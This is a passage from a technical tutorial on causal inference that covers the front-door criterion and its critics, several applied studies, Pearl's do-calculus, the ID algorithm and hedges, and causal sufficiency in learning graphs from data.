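Half the population smokes, so the average weights smokers and non-smokers equally. Tar raises the cancer rate by 20 percentage points, from 35% to 55%. Without the adjustment for smoking, the increase would appear to be 44 points, because most people with tar smoke and so are likely to carry the gene.

If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.53. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.37. The difference is 0.16, the correct effect. As in the linear version, it equals the effect of smoking on tar times the effect of tar on cancer, 0.8 × 0.2.

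Ordinary adjustment for tar, a mediator, would remove the whole effect of smoking and leave only bias. Among people with the same tar level, the cancer rate is 30 percentage points higher in smokers than in non-smokers, and the gene causes all of that difference.

The calculation depends heavily on smokers without tar and non-smokers with tar, two small groups that each make up 5% of the population. Without them, the analyst could not separate the effect of tar from that of smoking.

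### When a condition fails

Suppose smoking also causes cancer directly, adding 0.1 to its probability and raising the true effect to 0.26. Both of the smokers' rates in the table go up by 10 points, so both averages go up by 5 points and the difference between them stays the same. The formula still gives 0.16, and it would miss the entire direct effect however large it was. This matters for neural networks, where a single component is rarely a full mediator, as a later section explains.

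The 0.16 is still the part of the effect that passes through tar. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, describe work from 2020 that makes this interpretation precise. Under this interpretation, the formula measures how much the average outcome depends on the treatment's influence on the mediator, even if the treatment also affects the outcome directly. The interpretation requires its own assumption about how the mediator under one treatment relates to outcomes under another, and no experiment can observe both in the same person.

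The error is harder to interpret if the gene influences tar. If the probability of tar in the original model is changed to 0.1 + 0.6X + 0.2U, the true effect is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, but the formula gives about 0.24. Both steps produce overestimates. Smokers are more likely to carry the gene, so tar is 72 points more common among them than among non-smokers, although smoking causes only 60 of those points. Among people with the same smoking status, those with tar are more likely to carry the gene, so tar seems to raise the cancer rate by 33 points when it raises it by 20. The formula's estimate is still closer to the true effect than the raw gap of 44 points, but an analyst would not know how much closer.

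Data on X, M and Y alone cannot reveal either failure, because the front-door graph is compatible with every joint distribution of these three variables. Breum and colleagues cite a 2022 result that the criterion becomes testable under mild further assumptions. Without such a test, researchers have to justify the missing arrows from knowledge of the subject.

### Front-door steps in larger graphs

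Sometimes the three conditions hold only among cases that share the values of some measured variables W. The analyst can then apply the formula within each group and average over the groups:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m | x, w) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′, w) P(x′ | w).

In the eelworm study, last year's worms confound the effect of fumigation on the worm count at the end of the season. Fumigation changes that final count only through the worms that survive treatment. Last year's worms affect the survivors only through fumigation and the count before treatment, which the laboratory measured. Among plots with the same count before treatment, the surviving worms are therefore a front-door mediator between fumigation and the final count.

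Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. Pearl's formula for the effect of fumigation on yield is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z₁,z₂,z₃ P(y | z₂, z₃, x) P(z₂ | z₁, x) Σ_x′ P(z₃ | z₁, z₂, x′) P(z₁, x′).

The sum over x′ is the second front-door step, applied to the final worm count. The factor for yield needs no such sum, because no hidden cause influences yield directly. The front-door criterion alone does not justify this formula, because the fumigant may also affect the oats directly.

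### The dispute over smoking and tar

Pearl made the smoking example depend on the belief that smoking affects cancer only through tar. Many readers have found this and the other assumptions hard to believe. The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, commenting in the same issue of the journal, stressed that the hidden cause must have no direct effect on the mediator. They expected that anyone could only rarely assume this with confidence.

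Another statistician, David Freedman, had three objections to the example. The gene might influence tar deposits directly, the problem that doubled the estimate above. Smoking might cause cancer by other routes, which the formula would miss. And researchers cannot accurately measure tar in the lungs of living people.

Imbens adds that tar and cancer might share a hidden cause unrelated to smoking, such as a hazardous workplace, which would also bias the result. Suppose half of smokers and half of nonsmokers work in such a place. Let the probability of tar be 0.1 + 0.6X, plus 0.2 for these workers, and the probability of cancer be 0.1 + 0.2M + 0.3U, plus 0.3 for these workers. The true effect is again 0.12, but the formula gives about 0.18 because it overestimates the effect of tar on cancer, though it gets the effect of smoking on tar right.

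Imbens also compares the front-door criterion with instrumental variables, a method popular in economics. That method assumes that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment, while the front-door criterion assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator. Researchers can often randomise an instrument to ensure that no hidden cause influences it, but the design of an observational study cannot ensure this for a mediator.

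Pearl answered Freedman in a 2018 book for general readers. He wrote that he had no quarrel with the criticism of this particular example and, not being a cancer specialist, would defer to the experts. The same book suggested that front-door estimates might one day compete seriously with randomised trials. Imbens finds these two positions hard to reconcile. He argues that if the people who use the standard example won't defend its assumptions, it is difficult to imagine that many credible examples remain to be found.

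Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, sees "much truth" in the broader complaint that the graphical literature offers economists few substantive empirical examples. He blames the economists, who he says heard repeated warnings that graphs were ill-defined and deceptive. In epidemiology, by contrast, graphs came into common use.

This explains why economists neglected graphs, but not why the front-door criterion is rare elsewhere. Epidemiologists have long used graphs, yet the epidemiological applications that Breum and colleagues list date only from 2022 and 2023. They attribute the criterion's neglect mainly to concern that its assumptions are too restrictive. So far, Cox and Wermuth's expectation has held up well. The existing applications are useful mostly for showing what a credible mediator might look like.

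### Intending to do something and doing it

Some applications use a decision as the treatment and whether it is carried out as the mediator. Breum and colleagues describe two. Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin studied how signing up for job training affects later employment outcomes, with actual enrolment as the mediator. Marc Bellemare and colleagues studied how agreeing to share an Uber or Lyft ride affects tipping. Their mediator was whether the passenger ended up sharing the ride.

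In these settings nobody enrols without signing up, and nobody shares a ride without agreeing to. The full front-door formula therefore violates positivity, because it needs the outcomes of people who enrolled without signing up. But the average effect on those who did sign up is still identifiable. If they had not signed up they would not have enrolled, and the no-shows indicate what would then have happened to them. With E standing for an average, the effect is

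P(M = 1 | X = 1) × [E(Y | X = 1, M = 1) − E(Y | X = 1, M = 0)].

For instance, if 60% of those who signed up enrolled, and they later earned $1,000 more than the no-shows, then signing up raised the group's average earnings by $600.

People who never signed up drop out of this calculation, so it doesn't matter how they differ from those who did. But the people who enrolled must be comparable with the no-shows. This is doubtful for job training, since determined people are more likely both to turn up and to find work. Glynn and Kashin say the assumptions will not hold for job-training programmes.

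The ride-sharing design is more convincing. Whether a passenger gets a companion depends largely on whether a stranger nearby is going the same way, which has little to do with the passenger's generosity. Time and place could still influence both matching and tips, but a researcher can adjust for them. A harder problem is that agreeing to share may lower the fare even when nobody joins, and so could affect the tip directly.

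### Mobile stroke units

Piccininni, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Mobile Stroke Unit Care on Functional Outcomes*, applied the formula to patients in Berlin. A mobile stroke unit is an ambulance whose crew can diagnose and treat a stroke at the scene. The data came from B_PROUD, a study of the effect of dispatching these units, and covered February 2017 to May 2019. Many patients for whom a dispatcher sent a unit never received its care. Piccininni and colleagues wanted to know how the additional care itself affected patients' functioning three months later.

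Nobody had recorded how crews decided whether to wait for the stroke unit, which ruled out back-door adjustment. The mediator was the time from dispatch to thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves the clot. Stroke units plausibly shorten this time considerably. According to *Thrombolysis for acute ischaemic stroke*, the median in the Berlin study was 50 minutes for patients assigned a unit and 70 minutes for the others.

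Patients also did better when a unit was sent. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* gives the study's main result, from 1,543 patients: the odds of a worse disability score were 29% lower with dispatch (95% confidence interval 14% to 42%). But these results compare dispatch with no dispatch, so they cannot confirm the front-door analysis, which concerns the effect of receiving the care among patients for whom a unit had already set out.

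Treatment time is a better mediator than tar in some respects. Ambulance services can record it to the minute, and traffic and distance make it vary for reasons unrelated to the patient. But the assumptions are still open to challenge. The review that gives the treatment times also credits mobile units with better triage before hospital, which could help patients without speeding up thrombolysis, and the formula would miss that benefit. And if crews make different treatment decisions and also work faster when a stroke looks severe, then severity affects the treatment, the mediator and the outcome, as the gene did in the model where the formula doubled the effect.

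### Which conditions are necessary

Like the back-door criterion, the front-door criterion excludes some variables for which its formula is correct. Shpitser and colleagues found the exact conditions under which adjustment is correct, but nobody has yet found them for the front-door formula. Wu and Robeva (2026) made partial progress in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* by checking which of Pearl's three conditions are unnecessary for the formula.

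Of the three front-door conditions, only the requirement that M intercept every directed path from X to Y is necessary for the formula to be correct. If a directed path avoids M, we can choose probabilities so that this path carries the whole effect and M is unrelated to every other variable. The formula then reduces to P(y), which implies no effect, even though X does affect Y. The formula can still be correct when either or both of the other two conditions fail, and Wu and Robeva give an example graph for each case.

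They then prove that the formula is valid whenever:

- No back-door path from X to M is open.
- With M held fixed, no path from X to Y that begins with an arrow out of X is open. (If X contains several treatments, this covers only paths that do not pass through a second one.)

The requirement on back-door paths from X to M is Pearl's, and the new requirement replaces his other two. M must still intercept every directed path from X to Y, because a directed path that avoided M would remain open, but X no longer has to block every back-door path from M to Y.

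For example, suppose that smoking influences tar, that tar and lung inflammation share a hidden cause, and that tar and inflammation both influence cancer. Let M be the set containing tar and inflammation. M fails Pearl's criterion because tar ↔ inflammation → cancer is a back-door path from tar to cancer that smoking does not block. But the formula conditions on tar and inflammation together, and conditioning on inflammation blocks this path, so M satisfies the new criterion.

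A graph with two treatments shows why open back-door paths from X to M can also be harmless. In X₁ ← X₂ → M → Y, the path X₁ ← X₂ → M is an open back-door path from X₁ to the mediator. If the intervention sets both X₁ and X₂, the formula still correctly gives P(y | x₂). Even the new criterion rejects this case, so it is not necessary for the formula to be correct.

The new criterion is an improvement only when there are several mediators or several treatments. If a single treatment X affects a single mediator M, a hidden common cause of M and the outcome Y creates the path X → M ↔ Y. Holding M fixed opens this path, because M is a collider on it. The new criterion therefore does not answer Freedman's and Imbens's objections to the tar example.

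Wu and Robeva also prove that their new requirement is necessary. If a graph violates it, the formula is wrong for some distribution compatible with the graph. In their simplest example, X and Y are independent fair coins, and M is chosen at random from 0, 1, the value of X and the value of Y. X has no effect on Y, so the probability that Y = 0 is 1/2 whatever X is. But the formula gives 8/15 when X is set to 0 and 7/15 when X is set to 1, an apparent effect of about 7 percentage points.

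Computer algorithms can decide whether an effect is identifiable in any fully specified graph. A criterion is still useful because the analyst only has to defend claims about certain paths rather than the whole graph. Its simple formula can also be more practical. Breum and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that reduces a wide family of graphs to the front-door graph and argues that the general algorithm's formulas are sometimes impractical.

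### Treatments repeated over time

Many treatments are repeated. Breum and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that requires several doses. Unrecorded differences in behaviour may influence both who gets vaccinated and who gets infected, but researchers can measure biological responses after each dose. Those responses can serve as front-door mediators if the vaccine affects infection only through them and the unrecorded behaviour does not influence them directly.

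Arvid Sjölander and Rino Bellocco extended the criterion to this setting in 2013. Each treatment may affect the outcome only through mediators measured after it, and the hidden cause must not directly influence any mediator. A mediator may influence later treatments, as when a doctor reads a blood test before deciding on the next dose. For treatments a₀ and a₁, followed by mediators m₀ and m₁ respectively, the formula is

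P(y | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ_m₀,m₁ P(m₀ | a₀) P(m₁ | a₀, a₁, m₀) Σ_a₀′,a₁′ P(y | a₀′, a₁′, m₀, m₁) P(a₀′) P(a₁′ | a₀′, m₀).

As before, the first factors follow the mediators under the imposed treatments, and the inner sum averages over the treatments people actually received.

A direct calculation requires the full distribution of the mediators at each visit, which is hard to estimate when there are many mediators. Breum and colleagues avoid estimating it because the formula needs only the ratio of the mediators' probabilities under two treatment histories. They use Bayes' theorem to get this ratio by predicting the treatments from the mediators. Because each treatment is either given or not, ordinary methods for yes-or-no outcomes are enough for these predictions.

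They use this ratio in two estimators. The estimates converge on the correct value if the models of who receives treatment are right and either the outcome model or the models behind the mediator ratio are also right. In simulations with two time points and samples of 500 to 4,000, both estimators stayed accurate when some of the models were wrong but became biased when all of them were wrong. Both still require the causal graph to be right.

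### Peanuts and allergy

Breum and colleagues applied the method to a trial that had assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months either to eat peanuts or to avoid them. Not every family followed its instructions, and the reasons are generally unknown. The treatment was whether a child actually ate more than 3 grams of peanut a week on average between visits, according to regular telephone interviews. The mediators were three kinds of peanut-specific antibody in the blood, measured at 12, 30 and 60 months. The outcome was peanut allergy at 60 months, which doctors determined by giving the child peanut under supervision. The analysis also adjusted for sex, age, a skin-prick test and antibody levels at the start.

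The estimated risk of allergy was 7.8 percentage points lower with high consumption throughout the trial than with low consumption throughout (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 10.2). The second estimator gave a difference of 8.1 points. The observed risk was 7.0 points above the estimate for universal high consumption and only 0.8 points below the estimate for universal low consumption, which is surprising because the trial told one of its two groups to eat peanuts.

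Breum and colleagues think peanuts probably affect allergy entirely through the immune system, which makes full mediation more believable here than in the smoking example. However, the three antibodies may not capture the whole immune response. If they don't, the formula gives only the part of the effect that passes through them.

Peanut in the household is a more serious worry, because it may affect both a child's antibodies and the child's risk of allergy, whatever the child eats. The antibodies would then share a hidden cause with the outcome, as tar and cancer do in Imbens's objection. Proxies for such a cause can sometimes help, as a later section explains. Breum and colleagues leave it to future research to develop ways of judging how much a confounded mediator could change their estimates.

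## When hidden common causes make an effect unidentifiable

If peanut in the household affects both a child's antibodies and the child's risk of allergy, the front-door formula gives the wrong answer. The effect might still be identifiable with another formula. To rule out every formula, we need two models with the same graph and the same distribution of measured variables but different effects.

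### The bow

The smallest graph in which the effect of X on Y can be proved unidentifiable has only those two measured variables. X influences Y, and a hidden variable U influences both. It is called the bow graph because the two-headed arrow representing U curves over the arrow from X to Y like an archer's bow. The graph has no measured variable to adjust for and no mediator, so neither the back-door nor the front-door criterion applies.

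Suppose X equals 1 in half of all cases, and Y equals 1 in 75% of the cases with X = 1 and 25% of those with X = 0. Two models reproduce these data exactly:

- X is a fair coin, and Y takes the same value as X with probability 0.75. U influences nothing.
- U is a fair coin, X copies U, and Y takes the same value as U with probability 0.75. X has no influence on Y.

In the first model, setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.25 to 0.75, an effect of 0.5. In the second, intervening on X does not change U, so the probability is 0.5 either way and the effect is zero. Both models fit the bow, since an arrow means that one variable may influence another, not that it must. The data are the same in both cases, so any formula would give the same number for both models and be wrong for at least one of them.

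Many other models fit too. Let X copy U, and let the probability that Y = 1 be 0.5 + a(x − 0.5) + b(u − 0.5), where a + b = 0.5. All these models produce the same data, and the effect of X on Y is a. Since a can be anything from −0.25 to 0.75 while keeping every probability between 0 and 1, we can't tell from the data whether X makes Y more or less likely.

A bow also makes the effect unidentifiable when it is part of a larger graph. Pearl gives the example of a randomised trial in which some patients ignore their assignment, and unmeasured factors influence both who takes the treatment and who recovers. The random assignment is an instrument. It narrows the range of possible effects, but identifying a single value requires further assumptions, as a later section explains.

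### Three rules for removing interventions

Proving that an effect is identifiable requires a formula, and Pearl's 1995 article gives three rules for deriving one, called the do-calculus. Each rule rewrites a probability that contains do(), and a derivation succeeds once no do() remains. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

Rule 1 drops an observation:

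P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y once we delete the arrows into X. This condition is ordinary d-separation in the graph after the intervention on X.

Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Only back-door paths from Z remain after the deletion. Blocking them all removes the confounding between Z and Y, so observing Z = z is as informative about Y as setting it.

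Rule 3 drops an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we make two deletions. We first delete the arrows into X. In the resulting graph, we then delete the arrows into each member of Z that is not an ancestor of any member of W. The remaining paths include every route by which setting Z could change Y.

Without the exception for ancestors of W, Rule 3 would wrongly let us drop an intervention that matters once we condition on W. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking stains the fingers, and smoking has no effect on cancer. Cancer is more common than average among people with stained fingers, because most of them smoke and so tend to carry the gene. If an intervention made everyone smoke, stains would be unrelated to the gene, and the cancer rate among people with stains would equal the average.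 The intervention therefore changes the cancer rate among people with stains, even though smoking doesn't cause cancer.

The back-door formula takes two steps. First split the effect by the values of the adjustment set:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | x, z), and Rule 3 turns the second into P(z). The front-door derivation also uses Rule 2 in reverse to replace an observed mediator with one set by intervention.

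Huang and Valtorta point out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012, first published in 2006) that Rule 1 is redundant. Whenever Rule 1's condition holds, Rule 2 can turn the observation into an intervention, which Rule 3 can then delete.

### The eelworms again

The rules do not indicate which one to apply next, and a long derivation can easily go in circles. Pearl's fumigation study shows why a more systematic method is useful. Write X for fumigation, Y for the oat yield, and Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ for the three worm counts in order of time. The plain arrows are:

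- X → Z₂, X → Y
- Z₁ → Z₂
- Z₂ → Z₃, Z₂ → Y
- Z₃ → Y

The two unmeasured variables, last year's worms and the birds, produce two-headed arrows between X and Z₁, X and Z₃, and Z₁ and Z₃.

As earlier sections explained, neither criterion covers this graph, yet Pearl's formula computes the effect of X on Y.

### Districts

Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, showed how to split such graphs by grouping the measured variables into c-components (short for "confounded components"), also called districts. Two variables belong to the same district if a path of only two-headed arrows connects them. A variable with no two-headed arrow forms a district by itself. In the eelworm graph, X, Z₁ and Z₃ form one district, while Z₂ and Y each have their own.

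No hidden cause acts on more than one district, so the joint distribution splits into one factor per district. To find a factor, list all the measured variables so that causes come before their effects. Then, for each member of the district, take its probability given everything earlier in the list, and multiply these probabilities together. The order Z₁, X, Z₂, Z₃, Y gives

P(z₁, x, z₂, z₃, y) = [P(z₁, x) P(z₃ | z₁, x, z₂)] × P(z₂ | z₁, x) × P(y | x, z₂, z₃).

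The bracketed expression belongs to the district of X, and P(z₁, x) is short for P(z₁) P(x | z₁). The last factor omits z₁ because the yield is independent of the first worm count given the other variables.

Each factor is the distribution that the district's members would have if an intervention set every other variable. The data therefore determine the results of some experiments nobody has carried out, and the remaining problem is to use them to derive the result of the experiment we want.

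An intervention on X changes only the factor for X's own district, from which it removes the mechanism that normally determines X. If no child of X belongs to that district, we can remove the mechanism by summing the factor over all values of X. The probabilities of X's values add up to one, and no other mechanism in the district uses X. For the eelworms this gives

P(z₁, z₂, z₃, y | do(x)) = [Σ_x′ P(z₁, x′) P(z₃ | z₁, x′, z₂)] × P(z₂ | z₁, x) × P(y | x, z₂, z₃).

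Summing over the three worm counts produces Pearl's formula for the yield.

If X has a child in its district, the sum no longer works, because x also appears in that child's mechanism. Tian and Pearl prove that the effect of a single variable X on all the other variables is identifiable if and only if no path of two-headed arrows connects X with any of its children. For the effect on one outcome, the analyst can first delete every variable that is not an ancestor of the outcome. If the condition holds in the remaining graph, the effect is identifiable.

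The back-door criterion concerns back-door paths between the treatment and the outcome, but Tian and Pearl conclude that identifying the effect depends on blocking those between the treatment and the variables it directly affects on the way to the outcome. In the eelworm study, the fumigant directly affects the surviving worms and the oats, and no chain of hidden causes connects fumigation with either.

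A hidden cause of both the final worm count and the yield would make the effect unidentifiable, because the path X ↔ Z₃ ↔ Y would put the yield in the district of X. A hidden cause of Z₂ and Y would leave the effect identifiable but, contrary to what Pearl states, the formula would need a small correction. The factor for the yield would have to condition on z₁ as well, because Z₂ would become a collider between Z₁ and the new hidden cause.

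### The ID algorithm

For a single outcome, Tian and Pearl's condition is sufficient but not necessary. One example is the graph V → W → X → Y with the two-headed arrows V ↔ X and V ↔ Y. X and its child Y are in the same district because both are connected to V by two-headed arrows, and the other three variables are all ancestors of Y. The condition therefore fails, but the effect of X on Y is still identifiable.

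Ilya Shpitser and Pearl published an algorithm in 2006 that settles every such case, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. They named it ID. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe it as a simplified version of an earlier algorithm by Jin Tian. Huang and Valtorta use a closely related procedure, which is easier to follow by hand:

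1. Remove X from the graph, and keep only Y and the variables that still influence it.
2. Split these variables into districts. The effect is the product of one factor for each, summed over everything except Y.
3. For each of these districts, call it C, find the district T of the full graph that contains it. The data give the factor for T.
4. Within T, discard every variable that is not in C and has no directed path to C, by summing over its values.
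5. If the remaining variables fall into several districts, keep the one that contains C, compute its factor and return to step 4 with this smaller T.

The procedure succeeds for C when T contains only C. It fails when T still contains other variables and all of them are ancestors of C within T, because no step can remove them.

In the four-variable graph, step 1 leaves only Y, so C is {Y}. The district T is {V, X, Y}, with the factor P(v) P(x, y | v, w). Inside T, V is not an ancestor of Y, because the only directed path from V runs through W, which lies outside. Step 4 therefore sums over V. Without V, nothing connects X with Y by two-headed arrows, so they fall into separate districts, and dividing by the factor for X gives

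P(y | do(x)) = Σ_v P(x, y | v, w) P(v) / Σ_v P(x | v, w) P(v).

Only the right-hand side contains w, so if the graph is correct, the formula must give the same answer for every value of W. We can check this against data, so here the derivation also gives us a test of the graph.

The procedure takes less work on the eelworm study. When C is {Z₁, Z₃}, T also contains X, but X affects Z₃ only through Z₂, which is outside T, so step 4 removes X at once. In the bow graph, C is {Y} and T is {X, Y}. The procedure fails there because X is a parent of Y, so it cannot remove X.

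*Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes free software that runs the algorithm and, if the effect is unidentifiable, returns the part of the graph responsible.

### Hedges

When the procedure gets stuck, it leaves two nested sets. The outer one contains the treatment, the inner one does not, and two-headed arrows hold each of them together. Shpitser and Pearl call the structure behind such a failure a hedge. It consists of two sets of variables, F and a smaller set F′ inside it, that meet these conditions, if necessary after we delete surplus arrows:

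- Two-headed arrows connect all the variables within F, and likewise within F′.
- Every variable has at most one child in its set, and following the arrows leads to the same final variables, the roots, in both sets.
- The treatment lies in F but not in F′.
- Each root is the outcome or influences it along a path that avoids the treatment.

The bow is the simplest hedge, with F = {X, Y} and F′ = {Y}.

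A graph without any bow can still contain a hedge. Pearl's smallest example is the graph X → A → Y ← B, with hidden common causes X ↔ B and B ↔ A. No two variables are joined by both an arrow and a hidden common cause, but the hidden common causes connect X to its child A through B. The sets F = {X, A, B} and F′ = {A, B} form the hedge.

To see that this hedge prevents identification, let U₁ be the hidden cause of X and B, and let U₂ be the hidden cause of B and A. U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coins. As before, ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

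| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| X | U₁ | U₁ |
| B | U₁ ⊕ U₂ | U₂ |
| A | X ⊕ U₂ | U₂ |

In both models, A and B always agree, and their common value is a fair coin independent of X. The data are therefore identical. Now set X by intervention. In the second model A and B still agree. In the first, A no longer depends on U₁ but B does, so they agree only half the time. If Y equals 1 exactly when A and B differ, the intervention gives Y = 1 in half of all cases under the first model and never under the second. (Occasional random errors in A and Y would make every combination of values possible, as the definition of identifiability requires, and the two models would still disagree.)

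In both models, A and B are each fair coins after the intervention, so the effect of X on each is identifiable. But Y depends on how A and B vary together, which the data do not determine. Checking the links of a graph one at a time can therefore wrongly suggest that the effect of X on Y is identifiable.

Shpitser and Pearl use the same kind of construction to prove that every hedge prevents identification. In one model, each variable equals 1 if an odd number of its causes equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The other model is the same, except that the variables in F′ do not depend on anything outside F′. In the observed data, the hidden influences cancel at the roots in both models, but intervening on X disrupts the cancellation only in the first. Shpitser and Pearl also prove that the graph contains a hedge whenever ID fails, so an effect has a formula exactly when it has no hedge.

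If any of the objections to the smoking example holds, the graph contains a hedge. A direct effect of smoking on cancer creates a bow between smoking and cancer, and a gene that influences both smoking and tar creates one between those two. Imbens's hazardous workplace is a hidden common cause of tar and cancer, so F is {smoking, tar, cancer} and F′ is {tar, cancer}. In each case, no formula could recover the effect from data on the same three variables. The same is true of the peanut study if unmeasured household exposure influences both antibodies and allergy.

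### Why the search ends there

In 1995 Pearl left open whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. A proof was needed because plausible criteria often turned out to be incomplete. David Galles and Pearl, for example, had proposed a graphical test that combined and extended the back-door and front-door criteria. Others thought it was complete until Tian and Pearl found identifiable effects that it missed.

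In 2006, two pairs of researchers independently proved that the rules of do-calculus, together with ordinary probability, are enough to derive a formula for every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta started with an algorithm that they had proved complete in a companion paper, *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks*, and showed that each of its steps follows from Rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability. Shpitser and Pearl proved the same result using ID and the hedge. Their proof covers graphs in which each hidden variable influences at most two measured ones. Huang and Valtorta's proof allows hidden variables of any kind, though latent projection makes this difference matter little in practice. Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020) later simplified the do-calculus and restated a complete algorithm in terms of potential outcomes.

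Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, explain that if the algorithm fails, the researcher cannot obtain an answer without strengthening the assumptions. It helps to learn this before collecting a large sample.

The result applies to a fixed question, a fixed set of measured variables and purely observational data, and changing any of these can change whether the effect is identifiable. For example, a narrower question may be answerable when a broader one is not. Suppose X → M → Y and a hidden cause affects both X and M. The overall effect of X on Y is unidentifiable because of the bow between X and M. But among cases with the same value of M, X makes no further difference to Y, so P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | m). Shpitser and Pearl extend their algorithm to such conditional effects and prove that the extension is also complete.

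Measuring a variable that lies between the cause and the effect can also help identify the effect, and Pearl notes that it never hinders identification. The front-door graph is a bow with a measured mediator on its directed arrow.

A third possibility is to experiment on something easier to control than the treatment. Pearl's example is the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. Researchers cannot set cholesterol directly, but they can assign diets at random. The experiment identifies the effect of cholesterol if diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, and if the effect of cholesterol is identifiable when diet is randomized. The second condition fails when a hidden cause affects both cholesterol and heart disease, unless researchers also measure a suitable variable on the path from cholesterol to heart disease.

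### As hidden causes multiply

An analyst adds a two-headed arrow to the graph for each hidden common cause that can't be ruled out. Adding one never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable, and it can prevent identification that was possible before. The larger graph still allows every model that the smaller one did, including any two that imply the same distribution of the observed variables but different effects. Adding a plain arrow between variables already in the graph can't help either, for the same reason.

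They can worsen quickly. Pearl shows that the effect of X on Y is unidentifiable if X shares a hidden cause with even one child that leads to Y. Suppose X has ten such children and each shares a hidden cause with X with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The chance falls further as the number of children grows:

| Children of X that lead to Y | No bow if each has a 5% chance of one | No bow if each has a 20% chance |
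|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.001% |

An effect may be unidentifiable even without a bow, because hidden causes can connect X with a child through another variable, as B connected X with A. If we add ten measured variables that influence Y but are not affected by X, and each pair of variables shares a hidden cause with probability 0.2, then each of the ten connects X with at least one child with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.18. The chance that none of them does is about 0.14, so the chance of avoiding both bows and these connections is 0.11 × 0.14, or about 1.5%.

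These figures depend on hidden causes occurring independently, but one hidden cause may influence many variables. If X had a 0.2 probability of sharing a hidden cause with all ten of its children, and otherwise shared none with any of them, the chance of avoiding every bow would be 80% instead of 11%. This doesn't help in a system where hidden causes influence nearly every variable, because X then probably shares one with its children.

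Suppose the extreme case, in which every pair of measured variables shares a hidden cause. Then no variable's effect on any of its descendants is identifiable. Any directed path from a variable X to a descendant Y starts with an arrow from X to one of its children, and X and that child also share a hidden cause, which forms a bow. The only identifiable effects of single variables are those on non-descendants, which are zero by assumption.

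### The arrows an analyst leaves out

The theory takes the graph as given, including any absence of two-headed arrows. In the bow example, an analyst who omits the two-headed arrow will report an effect of 0.5, while one who includes it can say only that the effect lies between −0.25 and 0.75. Both graphs are compatible with every distribution of X and Y, so no amount of data on those two variables could show which graph is correct.

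Yang and Bareinboim connect the need for causal assumptions to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". Completeness guarantees that the algorithm draws every conclusion the graph supports, but a wrong graph still leads to a wrong formula. An analyst who cautiously draws a two-headed arrow wherever a hidden cause is conceivable will usually learn that the effect is unidentifiable. To get a formula, the analyst needs a reason to believe that certain hidden causes are absent, which usually has to come from knowledge of how the treatment came about.

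## Causal sufficiency and learning a graph from data

Analysts who know little about how a treatment came about can sometimes recover part of the graph from the data. A graph implies independences among its variables, so a computer can search for the graphs whose independences match those in the data. The simplest search methods assume causal sufficiency, which rules out hidden common causes.

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if it contains every common cause of two or more of its members. They exclude common causes that have the same value throughout the population, because a constant cannot make two variables vary together. For example, a study of only women does not need to include sex as a variable.

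Causal sufficiency is a much stronger requirement than having one measured adjustment set. In the earlier hospital example, adjusting for the hospital identifies the effect of treatment even if nobody recorded wealth. But hospital, treatment and recovery are not a causally sufficient set, because wealth influences both the hospital and recovery. In the eelworm study, three pairs of variables have hidden common causes, and the effect is still identifiable. So an analyst studying one treatment may not need causal sufficiency, but a method for recovering the whole graph has to either assume it or allow for hidden common causes.

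### Why analysts assume it

The main reason to assume causal sufficiency is to justify the causal Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines do not assume this condition for the measured variables when a common cause is missing. They show why with an example from the statistician Udny Yule. Suppose that half of all fathers and sons have some trait, that a tenth of mothers and daughters have it, and that nobody inherits it. If we pool equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs, 43% of the children whose parent has the trait have it too, compared with 30% of all children. A graph with no arrow between parent and child would therefore violate the Markov condition unless sex were added to the measured variables.

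When the graph is known and positivity holds, causal sufficiency also makes every effect identifiable, because the analyst has measured all the treatment's parents and can adjust for them.

Finally, causal sufficiency makes the search smaller. Four variables can form 543 graphs without cycles. If each of the six pairs may also share a hidden cause, each graph has 64 versions, for a total of 34,752. Many of these imply the same independences, so data cannot distinguish them. The rule for when this happens is simple under causal sufficiency. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes are not joined.

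### The PC algorithm on four variables

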